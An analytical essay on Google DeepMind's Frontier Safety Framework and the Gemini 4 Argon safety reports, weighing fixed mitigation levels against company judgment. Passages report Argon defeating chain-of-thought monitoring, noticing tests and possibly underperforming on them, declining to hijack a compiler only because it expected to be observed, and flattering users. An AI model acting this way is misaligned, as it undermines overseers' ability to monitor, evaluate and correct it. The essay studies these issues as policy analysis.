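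So for at least three weeks people used the model while nobody outside Google could find out whether it had set off an alert. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared developers' tests in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The comparison notes that the model crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift but reached neither of the two cyber CCLs in version 2.0 of the framework.

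Google did not break its framework here, because version 2.0 required only a response plan after an alert, and the company had not committed to publishing that plan. But the April card shows that a loophole in version 2.0 could have mattered. The framework required approval of the safety case only before general availability, and Google called the model a preview and planned to release its technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. If the preview had reached a CCL, Google could have argued that the approval was not yet due, although anyone could already use the model.

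Google's reporting improved with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when the company published both a model card and a separate framework report. Google wrote in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN, cyberattacks, machine learning research and manipulation, along with an exploratory approach to misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's review of Gemini 3 thought Google had done better than with 2.5 because it released the safety results with the model.

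However, Samadi points out in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that Google spread its claim about Gemini 3 Pro over a model card, a framework report and a supplement on methods. He argues that the form of such documents affects what a reader can test. Companies commonly compress their internal evidence into scorecards and labels, he writes, and then tie the labels to their own policies. "Alert threshold reached" is one such label, and it is useful mainly to readers who know where Google set the threshold.

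In February 2026, Google used the same label for Gemini 3.1 Pro. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, an entry on a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, records that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold and was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor.

Google's cyber alert went off for a model launched in March 2025 and again eleven months later. In October 2026, a year and a half after the first model's launch, Google still described the much stronger Argon as possibly "approaching" the CCL. Google may have set the alert threshold cautiously, which would be to its credit, or the alert may have carried little information about how close the danger was. To tell which, a reader would need to know the threshold and whether Google had changed it between the two models.

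### What Google flagged in Argon

Google published two main safety documents on Argon. One is a 14-page model card, dated 13 October 2026 in Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*. The other is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), posted on Google's blog on 13 October, also describes Google's approach.

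In the executive summary of the report, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Google described a "significant step up" from earlier Gemini models in the abilities that the framework covers. It wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" these levels:

- the cyber uplift CCL, because the model might significantly help people who plan high-impact cyberattacks
- the CBRN uplift CCL, for biological information only
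- the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, because the model might undermine or evade human oversight if nobody took further measures.

The problematic term is "approaching". "Unmitigated" only reflects how the framework defines a critical capability level (CCL), and "cannot rule out" is a cautious standard because it lets Google act on an uncertain result.

Whether a model is approaching a CCL or has reached it decides how much the framework required of Google:

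| Model | Version in force | Google's finding | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | Cyber alert threshold crossed, CCL not reached | A response plan |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0 | Cyber alert threshold reached | A response plan |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if it is only approaching the CCLs | 3.1 | "Cannot rule out" approaching two CCLs and a TCL | A response plan |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if Google treats the CCLs as reached | 3.1 | The same | A safety case, acceptable residual risk, and Security Level 2+ or security that Google judges adequate |

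Google's conduct fits the stricter reading better. It wrote that it had put safeguards in place in response to the new abilities, it tested them, and it let vetted organizations use the model before anyone else. But a response plan could have included all of this, so the summary doesn't show whether Google was required to do it. The answer matters most for the security of the model's weights, because Google recommends Security Level 2+ for models at these CCLs and recommends no level for models that are only close to them.

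The finding on stealth is even harder to check. A model reaches that TCL as soon as Google cannot rule out the danger, and Google in effect wrote that it could not rule out Argon approaching that point. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show this statement to be false.

Google did not include the machine learning research CCLs in this list. It reported that it had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. The framework has not included a figure for such an acceleration since version 3.0, so if Google found that Argon made its research 60 percent faster, an outsider could not tell whether this was "significant".

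### The safeguards

Google protects Argon with defense in depth, meaning several imperfect layers that an attacker has to get past. Mowshowitz describes layers at three stages. During training, Google filters the data and trains the model further on examples and rewards. While people use the model, Google checks inputs and outputs with classifiers (programs that judge whether a text is dangerous) and fixed text patterns, and uses probes to read the model's internal signals. After release, Google looks for signs of deliberate misuse and takes action against accounts.

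This is close to the "full suite of prevailing industry safeguards" that Google wanted at deployment level 1 in 2024. Mowshowitz calls the layers that operate during use "the standard stack", so a reader could be somewhat confident that Argon would have met that level.

To guard against misbehavior by the model itself, Google uses what it calls AI control, which is meant to limit the damage if training has failed to give the model the right goals. Google scans its training environments for weaknesses and monitors the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. An alarm activates a dedicated response team, and Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) adds that the monitors can stop the model mid-task.

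Google considers reading a model's chain of thought one of its most effective techniques. To preserve it, the company avoids training the model against its monitors, because a model penalized for suspicious thoughts might learn to leave them out without changing its behavior.

Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but Mowshowitz reports that the model can often defeat the monitoring when it has an incentive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. At the stealth TCL, Google may accept the risk because of its safeguards or because of its judgment about the model's inclinations, so weaker monitoring makes the decision depend more on that judgment.

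Google did add an assessment of those inclinations, which covers cheating and overreach, among other things. Some of the evidence is ambiguous. In reasoning that Mowshowitz quotes, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler (the program that turns source code into software a computer can run) because it expected to become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but a model that behaves well because it expects to be observed might behave differently when it doesn't.

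### How well the safeguards work

Google's Argon report has eight pages on tests of the misuse safeguards. The tests assess coverage, meaning whether the safeguards recognize the whole range of dangerous requests, and adversarial robustness, meaning how well they hold up against someone trying to get past them. Google tested coverage for cyberattacks and CBRN, and robustness for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. It also grades how severe each jailbreak is.

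An invented example shows why a reader needs all of this. Suppose people send a model 10,000 undisguised dangerous requests a year and the safeguards catch 99 percent, so 100 get through. Suppose also that twenty skilled attackers who know a jailbreak send 100 requests each. If the jailbreak works on every request, another 2,000 get through, for a total of 2,100. If it works on only one request in fifty, another 40 get through, for a total of 140. Someone who saw only the 99 percent coverage figure could not tell these situations apart.

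Google reported on robustness, which its framework did not require. According to Help Net Security, Google said that internal and external red teams had tested the safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse before the broad release. Deployment level 2 prescribed this order in 2024. When Rohin Shah and his colleagues defended the framework that year by citing completed work, they could point only to tests of dangerous abilities, but with Argon, Google could also point to tests of safeguards.

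Level 2 would have added a target that Google had set in advance. Google evidently has such targets for some tests, because it wrote in the model card that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". That statement appears in the results on Google's general safety policies, so it may not apply to the CCLs. Mowshowitz commented that this wording did not make him feel great. His unease is understandable, because readers learn little from a pass when Google doesn't give the thresholds or say who set them.

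A published result is also useful if Google never says how much misuse it is prepared to accept. If Google tested Argon's successors by the same method, outsiders could see whether protection had improved or weakened.

### Defenders first

Google trained Argon to defend computer systems, and says it can find, confirm and fix a critical software flaw without human help. Because attackers also want to find and confirm flaws, Google released the model in stages. Organizations in its Fairwind Program, which it calls trusted cyber defenders, got it first. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that these defenders and Google's own teams would get Argon "without cyber guardrails". Paying users of Google's API and subscribers to its most expensive plan were to get it next.

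Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that, under the program, Google vets each organization, limits access to approved teams, and bars organizations from reselling or sharing their access.

When a model has no cyber guardrails, preventing cyber misuse depends almost entirely on these restrictions, so the risk depends on how many people have access and how carefully they are vetted. Suppose 40 organizations each have 25 approved people, and one account in 500 ends up with an attacker each year. Two attackers a year would then have the model without guardrails. With 400 organizations, there would be 20. Google did test Argon, so it hardly needed version 3.1's exemption for small private releases, but the example shows how much the risk can depend on what counts as "small".

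The benefits are also difficult to check. According to Help Net Security, Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw, missed by earlier leading models, that exposed sensitive personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. It had good reason to withhold the name while the flaw was unfixed, but until someone else confirms the discovery, outsiders have only Google's account of it.

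The old deployment level 2 would have fitted this release only in part. It called for refusals and filters, but Google had deliberately removed the cyber ones for defenders who need to study attacks. The company would have had to argue in its safety case that vetting could replace them, or else make an exception. The level also called for monitoring and logging of large internal uses. That would have been useful here because Google's own teams are among those who get Argon without cyber guardrails, and a reader of the old level would have known to ask about the logs.

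The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's promise to collect feedback and improve the guardrails before giving the model to developers, businesses and consumers "as soon as possible". The newspaper thought Google also wanted to avoid a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the US government over Anthropic's Mythos models. A staged release gives a company time to find weak points while few people can exploit them.

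### Who tested it

Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention outside testers. On 28 April 2025, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" without identifying them. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, found that none of the technical reports Google published by June named the testers or stated whether governments had taken part. PauseAI considered this an explicit violation of one of Google's commitments, since reporters had asked the company directly. Its evidence on the missing information is specific and easy to check, but a campaign group has an interest in the harsher interpretation. In November, a reader of Mowshowitz's Gemini 3 review again asked why the external testers were not named.

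If a report names who tested a model, readers can ask how much time the testers had, whether they could try the model without its safeguards, and whether Google's summary of their findings is fair. Readers can also find out whether the testers depend on Google for most of their income.

For Argon, Google wrote a general section on independent external safety testing and separate sections on external tests for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also announced that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. In 2025, PauseAI had listed government involvement among the things it found missing, and Google has become more open on this point.

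Whether Google or an outside group runs a test, the model may recognize that it is being tested and perform worse than it could, either on purpose or because it becomes more careful. Mowshowitz writes that Argon notices tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Google examined test awareness and deliberate underperformance as part of its CBRN assessment. If Argon did hold back, Google's finding that it might be approaching the CBRN CCL would understate its capabilities.

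Fixed mitigation levels would not have helped anyone notice this, because they set what a company must do once a model has reached a CCL and don't cover a model that only appears not to have reached it. Readers can learn how seriously Google takes this possibility only from the longer reports.

### Mowshowitz's complaints

Mowshowitz was pleased to get 217 pages and thought Argon's abilities did not raise the most serious concerns, but he found the report frustrating. He wrote that it often went into the wrong details and often gave scores without any way to tell what they meant. He called the threshold table's layout "very sloppy and confusing" and had to offer his own interpretation of it. He also wanted more detail on the safeguards, which Google kept vague to protect trade secrets.

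The page counts give his complaint about details some support. The section on manipulation, which is not among the levels Google flagged, is about fifteen pages long. The section on cyberattacks, which Google did flag, is about seven, and the tests of all the misuse safeguards take up eight. Page counts are a crude measure, since one good table can be as informative as ten pages of text, but they suggest that a report's length is a poor guide to how much it contains about the decision to release.

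His most serious charge is that Google spun its results. He noticed that it compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3.1 Pro flatters users in 8 percent of conversations, 3.8 Flash in 4 percent and Argon in 5 percent. Google could truthfully report an improvement over 3.1 Pro without telling readers that Argon was worse than the newer 3.8 Flash.

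The framework does not list sycophancy as a danger, but the same habit of reporting results against a chosen baseline would do more harm in the chapter on misuse. Many of the framework's judgments compare a model with an unprotected model, a rival's model or an earlier version, and the choice of baseline can strongly influence the result.

Google wrote that it had expanded its reporting because AI abilities are advancing quickly and the risks require "greater transparency and accountability to the public". The new material assesses how far AI has automated research at Google DeepMind and the danger of losing control of a model. Trade secrecy is a fair reason for not explaining how a classifier works, and the explanation could also help attackers. But neither reason applies to the thresholds or the comparisons. Google could publish a clear table and use the same two older models for comparison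 throughout without revealing any secrets.

### Argon and the old levels

A reader of the Argon documents could have checked some things that outsiders cannot check today, though fewer than one might expect, if Google had assigned its 2024 mitigation levels to CCLs and a model at the cyber or CBRN CCL had needed security level 2 and deployment level 2.

| | What Google published on Argon | What the old levels would have added |
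|---|---|---|
| Was a trigger declared? | Yes, but as "cannot rule out" and "approaching" | Nothing, since the levels apply only once a CCL is reached |
| Were the safeguards named? | Yes, by type | A duty to set a robustness target before release and meet it |
| Was the security level stated? | The chapter on mitigations has no heading on protecting the weights | A named level, under which only the core research team can reach the weights alone, with exceptions for business need |
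| Was a safety case or its conclusion published? | Conclusions on each area of misuse and on the safeguards, with no heading for a safety case | A duty to write a safety case, but not to publish it |

The row on security shows the largest gap. The mitigations chapter of Google's Argon report has five parts: training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, AI control and trusted access. Hindustan Times lists the areas that Google wanted to strengthen before the wide release as misuse, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), monitoring for misalignment, and isolation of the environments in which the model works. Neither list includes theft of the weights. Google raised its recommendation to Security Level 2+ only five months before it announced Argon, and saying whether Argon's weights have that protection would have told an attacker almost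 nothing. Google may still guard the weights very well and prefer not to discuss it.

The old levels alone would not have closed the gap, because version 1.0 did not commit Google to publishing anything about a model's security. But they would have made Google's silence easier to interpret. If the rule said that a model at this CCL needs security level 2, a journalist could ask Google whether Argon had it, and a refusal to answer would be newsworthy. Under version 3.1, Google can reply that it judges its security adequate, and the journalist has no listed level to check that answer against.

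For safeguards, nearly the reverse is true. Readers would have learned from the old table that a target existed, and they get results from the Argon report. Google had the two at different times, and each is of limited use alone. A robustness score means more to someone who knows what score Google needed, and a target only states what Google intends until someone measures the safeguards against it.

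The part of the Argon report that most resembles a safety case is its assessment of the risk of losing control, which has sections on scope, details and key assumptions. Barrett and colleagues, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, had struggled to work out the scope of Google's earlier argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and challenged an assumption on which it depended. A reviewer of the Argon assessment can start from a list of assumptions. For misuse, Google provides threat models, test results and conclusions, which are most of the materials for a safety case, but an outsider would have to assemble them into an argument and guess whether Google's governance body had accepted the same one.

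Any such reviewer would have to work quickly. Gemini 4 Neon, which replaced Argon, was the fourth Gemini 4 model Google released in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. A team that took three months, as Barrett and colleagues did, and started on Argon's documents on 13 October would finish in January, about two months after Neon replaced Argon.

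Google says that Neon keeps "Carbon-level" protections against severe misuse, Carbon being another of the four models. This assures readers that protection has not fallen, provided they know how good Carbon's was. Neither model has a card on Google DeepMind's list of model cards, in a version whose newest entry dates from 5 November, though Google may have added them since. A fixed level would have been clearer here, because "deployment level 2" would have meant the same thing for Argon, Carbon and Neon, and readers would not have needed one model's report to understand another's safeguards.

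## The case for fixed levels and the case for judgment

Lawmakers faced the choice between fixed levels and judgment long before frontier models existed. They can set a speed limit of 70 miles per hour or tell people to drive at a reasonable speed. Legal scholars call the speed limit a rule and the demand for reasonable driving a standard or a principle.

In *From Principles to Rules*, a study of how governments should regulate frontier AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use driving to illustrate the difference between rules and principles. Drivers know in advance what a speed limit allows, and a police officer can check with a speed camera. If drivers have to follow a principle instead, they must work out what it requires, and someone has to decide case by case whether they got it right. Schuett and colleagues see a spectrum between rules and principles and look for the right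 point on it for each requirement.

Google's commitments fall along this spectrum. Deployment level 2 of version 1.0, with its target set before release, was fairly close to a rule. Security Level 2+ is in the middle, because it specifies the attacker but not the measures. The "acceptable level" of residual risk in version 3.1 is close to a standard like "drive at a reasonable speed".

### Why fix the levels in advance?

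A fixed level is easier to check. According to Schuett and colleagues, regulators usually find it easier to establish whether a company followed a rule than whether it acted consistently with a principle, and the company can also be more certain whether it is complying. Zach Stein-Perlman and Zvi Mowshowitz raised a similar concern in 2024, complaining that Google had not tied any safeguard to any test result.

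Fixed levels also let outsiders compare companies. RAND made a version of this argument when it asked for a shared understanding of what security measures achieve. The passages that METR collected from company policies in December 2025 show how much a reader can do when companies name the attackers they have in mind:

- Google, in version 3.0, recommended SL2 for a model at the CBRN CCL, which means protection against professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts.
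- Microsoft wanted protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for any model it rated high-risk.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote that its security was sufficient against a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state.
- Anthropic wanted to be highly protected against most attempts by organized criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. This was its ASL-3 standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level).

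A reader can rank these roughly without knowing anything about the companies' systems, and Google's goal was the lowest. Four months later, Google added insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to its misuse level, though there is no evidence that such comparisons prompted the change. Readers can't compare deployment safeguards in the same way, because Google aims for "acceptable" risk while Microsoft aims to keep risk "at medium".

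Another advantage of fixed levels is that a company has to prepare early. For example, the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under EU law, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. If a company also sets safeguards for that tier, its engineers know what to build. They can't easily build toward "an acceptable level", because they learn what the reviewers accept only when the reviewers see the finished work.

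The argument from commercial pressure is that if a company chooses safeguards after training a model, the people a delay would hurt take part in the decision, but the people an attack would hurt do not. If it sets the level years ahead, nobody knows which launch it will delay. No single critic has stated this argument, which is a reconstruction, but Stein-Perlman came close when he noted that Google planned to write its response after a model had reached a threshold.

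A perfectly rational company would decide the same way both times, since the delay costs as much and prevents as much harm whenever it decides. So the argument depends on the claim that people give too much weight to a launch they have promised. Schuett and colleagues make the related assumption that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest. Google has published nothing that settles whether its reviewers resist the pressure to launch.

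### Why leave room for judgment?

The main complaint about listed measures is that they go out of date. Schuett and colleagues write that rules for emerging technologies need frequent updates, which can be hard to make. Google gave the same reason for leaving RAND's measures out of its framework. Its deployment safeguards have changed quickly. For Gemini 4 Argon, it used probes on the model's internal signals, a safeguard that was not among the examples it gave in 2024.

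However, a list of measures goes out of date faster than a target. If Google had set a target in 2024 of fewer than ten successful attacks a year from a certain kind of model, it could have met that target with probes, filters or something nobody had invented yet. The target might need revising if the attacks became more harmful, for instance, but a new technique wouldn't make it obsolete. The risk of going out of date is therefore a good reason to drop level 1's list, but not level 2's target.

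Rules can also lead a company to do the minimum. Schuett and colleagues warn that companies may adopt a box-ticking attitude or even game the rules, and cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them, so the cars passed but polluted far more on the road.

The scandal is an awkward example for defenders of judgment, though. Volkswagen gamed the test, but researchers could prove the cheating by measuring the exhaust on the road and comparing it with a legal limit. If the law had required only "acceptable" emissions, Volkswagen could have argued that its cars complied.

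A fixed threshold can also be almost perfectly checkable and still protect people very little. For release, xAI's framework, which METR quotes, requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49 percent of the tested cases would pass. xAI planned to add thresholds based on other tests.

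The last objection is that rules fit some cases badly. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones. The 70-mile limit stops a careful driver from going faster on an empty road, yet it permits 70 in thick fog. Microsoft defended its qualitative thresholds on similar grounds, saying that they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the field is still learning. Google wanted to tailor its deployment safeguards to each risk and use. The old deployment level 2 would have only partly fitted Google's decision to give vetted defenders Argon without cyber guardrails. Judgment also lets Google's reviewers consider what rival models already allow.

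Flynn and colleagues defended version 3.0 by saying that Google's framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. Google gave the same reason for having levels in 2024, so this does not favor judgment over levels. Their stronger point was that the company had drawn on lessons from using earlier versions and would keep revising the framework as it learned more. But a company can also revise a table of levels, as Google did when it raised its recommended security level.

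Nor does the variety of uses make fixed deployment levels impossible. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has four of them, which it has mapped to its capability thresholds. They rise with the strength of the attacker, much as RAND's security levels do:

- At level 2, even a determined person should not be able to get weapons advice reliably.
- At level 3, the safeguards should resist sophisticated attempts at misuse.
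- At level 4, they should resist concerted attempts that have the support of a state.

G42's levels have their own faults. Level 2 covers both chemical weapons and fraud material, and "reliably" could mean one success in ten or one in a thousand. But an outsider who knew a G42 model needed level 3 would know roughly what the company had promised. Google could have built a similar scale for deployment when it adopted RAND's for security.

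### What legal theory predicts

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is an economic analysis that distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Either way, someone has to work out what behavior is appropriate. The lawmaker does this once for a rule, but everyone subject to a standard has to do it for themselves, and then the court does it again.

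A simple formula captures the comparison. Let F be the cost of working out a rule in advance, r the cost of applying the rule to one case, s the cost of judging one case without a rule, and n the number of cases that arise while the rule is still useful. The rule is cheaper if

F + n × r < n × s

which means that n has to be larger than F / (s − r).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts need 600 working days to write a good rule for safeguards at the cyber CCL. Applying the rule to a model takes 10 days, and judging a model without it takes 50. The rule saves 40 days per model, so it makes up for the time spent writing it after 15 models. If Google has five such models a year and the rule becomes outdated after two years, Google will apply it only ten times. Writing and applying the rule would then take 700 days, compared with 500 for judging each model separately.

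So the theory favors judgment when cases are few or novel, since novelty makes a rule harder to write and shortens its useful life. This is the best theoretical defense of Google's move away from levels.

But the calculation changes if companies share the work. Six companies with five such models a year each would apply the rule sixty times in two years, which would take 1,200 days instead of 3,000. A rule that takes too much time to be worthwhile for one developer can therefore save time across an industry. Google often argues that safeguards work only if the whole field adopts them. By the same reasoning, it should favor common levels over leaving each company to judge its own models.

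Mistakes would do far more harm than extra working days, and here the theory gives no clear answer. Suppose a rule written in advance lets through a dangerous model in 4 percent of cases. If careful reviewers make this mistake in 2 percent of cases, judgment is safer and worth the extra days. If reviewers under pressure to launch make it in 6 percent of cases, the rule is safer. When the stakes are high, the choice therefore depends mostly on how independent the reviewers are, and Google doesn't say who they are.

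High stakes also make it risky to wait for a court, because a judge cannot undo a mass-casualty attack. Google's staff do decide what is acceptable before a release, which is better than deciding afterwards. But under the framework, nobody outside the company reviews that decision later, so Google's reviewers do not face the check that makes legal standards work. A driver who isn't sure what "reasonable" means, for example, still has a reason to be careful, because a judge may decide the question after an accident. Google also knows much better than outsiders how much a safeguard would slow its work or reduce its sales. A company can exaggerate these effects to argue for lighter safeguards when others can't see them.

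Kaplow separates the question of when a law's content is decided from how simple or complex the law should be. Much of the dispute over Google's framework treats the two as one question. But a month before a release, Google could commit to a detailed target, tailored as closely as it liked to one model and one group of users. Its wish for flexibility was therefore a reason to vary the safeguards, but not to leave the target open until after the tests.

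### Principles need someone to check them

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with high-level principles, add a few rules where they can, and become more specific as good practices emerge. They compare two fields where specific rules have worked differently.

American biological laboratories have four Biosafety Levels, each with specific measures, down to the placement of sinks for washing hands. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on them. American nuclear regulators also imposed specific requirements on power plants, but these did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the industry found them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the regulator moved toward principles. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators at first knew more about the technology than companies did, because the American military had developed it, whereas AI regulators know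 less than AI companies.

Schuett and colleagues make their recommendation on the condition that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and they want governments to urgently build the expertise for this. Google's framework does not meet that condition, since Google wrote the principles, interprets them and decides whether it has followed them. The paper's advice rests on seven assumptions. Several describe Google's situation well, including that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to invent better ones. Others are reasons for outside oversight, including that developers' incentives differ from the public's and that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

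They also expect requirements to become more specific over time. Google's security commitments have done so, moving from no assigned level in 2024 to SL2 and then to a described SL2+, but its deployment commitments have gone from a required target to an "acceptable" result. If a company prefers principles because the science is young, it should be able to say when the science will be mature enough to set a number.

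Anthropic's experience suggests that companies may abandon fixed commitments under pressure too. In the 2025 version of its policy, which METR quotes, Anthropic wrote that if it could not meet its ASL-3 standard or find an equivalent stopgap, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. In the meantime, it would not train models of equal or greater ability. It replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is one case, and it doesn't show that judgment would have protected anyone better, because a company that gives up a burdensome promise would probably also avoid a burdensome judgment.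 The fixed wording did make the retreat obvious, because anyone could compare the two texts. Google's own hold, which it also dropped, had been much less of a promise.

### How outside raters judged the safeguards

METR looks for nine elements in companies' policies: capability thresholds, security for weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, thorough testing, a timetable for tests, accountability, and a procedure for updates. It records whether each element is present but does not rate its quality. Version 3.0 of Google's framework had all nine, as did the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

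This kind of survey doesn't measure how specific a policy is, so it is a poor way to judge what Google lost. METR's first edition, in August 2024, had already found most of the same elements in the three policies it covered, including Google's. Google could therefore replace four deployment levels with a review process and still have "deployment mitigations" in METR's table. METR also lists Google among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, although version 3.0 of Google's framework had only its security condition and did not mention a hold.

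The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, looked more closely at what the frameworks contain. In a comparison of mitigation measures that has no grades of its own, it took its criteria from the EU's code of practice. These ask for appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life, a security goal that names the attackers, and suitable measures to reach that goal. The institute's remarks on the five companies with a framework were:

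| Framework | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Clearly defined attackers and a list of required measures | Measures are high-level outcomes, without "actionable and measurable protocols" |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Ways to assess how well its example safeguards work | Safeguards are only illustrative examples |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Security levels that follow RAND's, and a process for deployment | No specific measures for the security levels |
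| Meta, version 1.1 | Some examples of safeguards | No fixed set of safeguards |
| xAI, August 2025 | Safeguards for misuse and loss of control | Safeguards do not correspond to its thresholds |

For three other developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the institute found no public safety framework.

Nearly all the weaknesses are failures to be specific. The criteria partly explain this, because a rater can easily see whether a framework names attackers and measures but can't tell from the text whether the measures are "appropriate". A company that made a specific commitment to weak safeguards might therefore score better than one that kept strong safeguards under a vague commitment. Likewise, Google's low marks for detail would be no evidence that Gemini's weights are badly protected.

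The institute partly made up for this by describing what companies did as well as what they wrote. It reported that after Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the cyber alert, Google tested more often and introduced safeguards sooner. This is evidence for the view that Google acts sensibly without fixed levels, although it concerns an alert, not a CCL. The institute also recorded when companies test. Anthropic still gave figures for its testing schedule in 2025, but the institute could describe Google's tests only as regular and adjustable.

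Outsiders can use these comparisons to learn which frameworks are checkable, but they would need raters with access to the companies' internal information to judge whether the companies themselves are safe.

### What companies must write down and follow

Three documents now call for companies to have a framework of this kind: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024; California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law that covers large frontier developers; and the EU's code of practice, which applies to the companies that sign it, including Google.

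| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk | Define measurable risk tiers, at least one of them not yet reached |
| Deployment safeguards | Explain how the company will keep risks within the thresholds | Describe how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use | Apply appropriate safeguards that are robust enough under attack |
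| Security of weights | Invest in security, including against insiders | Describe how it secures unreleased weights | Name the attackers and apply suitable measures, including some against insiders |
| Duty to follow | A voluntary pledge | The company must publish its framework, implement it and comply with it | A commitment by each signatory |

SB 53 makes the biggest difference to the dispute, because it turns a company's own promises into legal duties. A developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law does not set the level of the safeguards, but it requires the company to describe its approach, which can be vague.

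Suppose one company promises SL3 protection for the weights of any model at its biological threshold, and a second promises SL3 protection "or security that we otherwise judge adequate". Both let their security slip to SL2 and release such a model. The first company has not complied with its framework, while the second has complied if its staff judged SL2 adequate. The first company is in more legal trouble because it made the clearer promise, although the danger to the public is the same.

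So a framework built on judgment is easier to comply with under SB 53, and a careful lawyer would advise a company to write one. There is no evidence that this influenced Google's wording, but Google will have an incentive to avoid specifics each time it revises the framework.

Officials could still enforce the law against some failures. If Google released a model at a CCL without any decision by its governance function, it would break its own framework, and officials could check this by asking for the record of the decision. But they would find it very hard to show that a decision was wrong.

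Google could comply just as easily with other parts of the law. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and Google's statement that it may involve outside experts "as needed" seems to do this. The law is more exact about harm, defining a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Google uses the word "severe" in its CCLs without defining it, and could readily adopt these figures.

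The EU's code is harder to satisfy with judgment alone. It requires measurable tiers, and outsiders can't measure a CCL that depends on unlisted scenarios and an undefined "severe scale", though Google may measure it internally. The code also requires signatories to name the attackers they want to keep out, which Google does by using RAND's levels. The code's measures go further than those in Google's framework, covering interfaces that protect the weights from people with access, defenses against insiders, and checks that the security works. Google's list for level 2+ gives things that its measures "may include". But on the central question of how much safety is enough, the code also relies on "appropriate" and "acceptable".

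The Seoul commitments are the least detailed but in one respect the most demanding, because companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Google does not say in version 3.1 that it would stop development. Since Google also decides what is acceptable, it would be hard to show that it had broken the Seoul pledge.

Schuett and colleagues expect laws to be general and lower-ranking documents, such as regulations and technical standards, to supply the details. In California, the law leaves the details to the company's framework, and Google's framework leaves many of them to an unnamed governance function. The details that matter most to an outsider, such as how many successful attacks are too many, may then be written down only in internal documents, or not at all. A shared technical standard could fill this gap by assigning each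 type of dangerous ability a minimum security level and a required result for red-team tests. An expert body could update it every year. Developers would share the cost of writing the standard, and no company would be at a legal disadvantage for being the only one to commit to a number.
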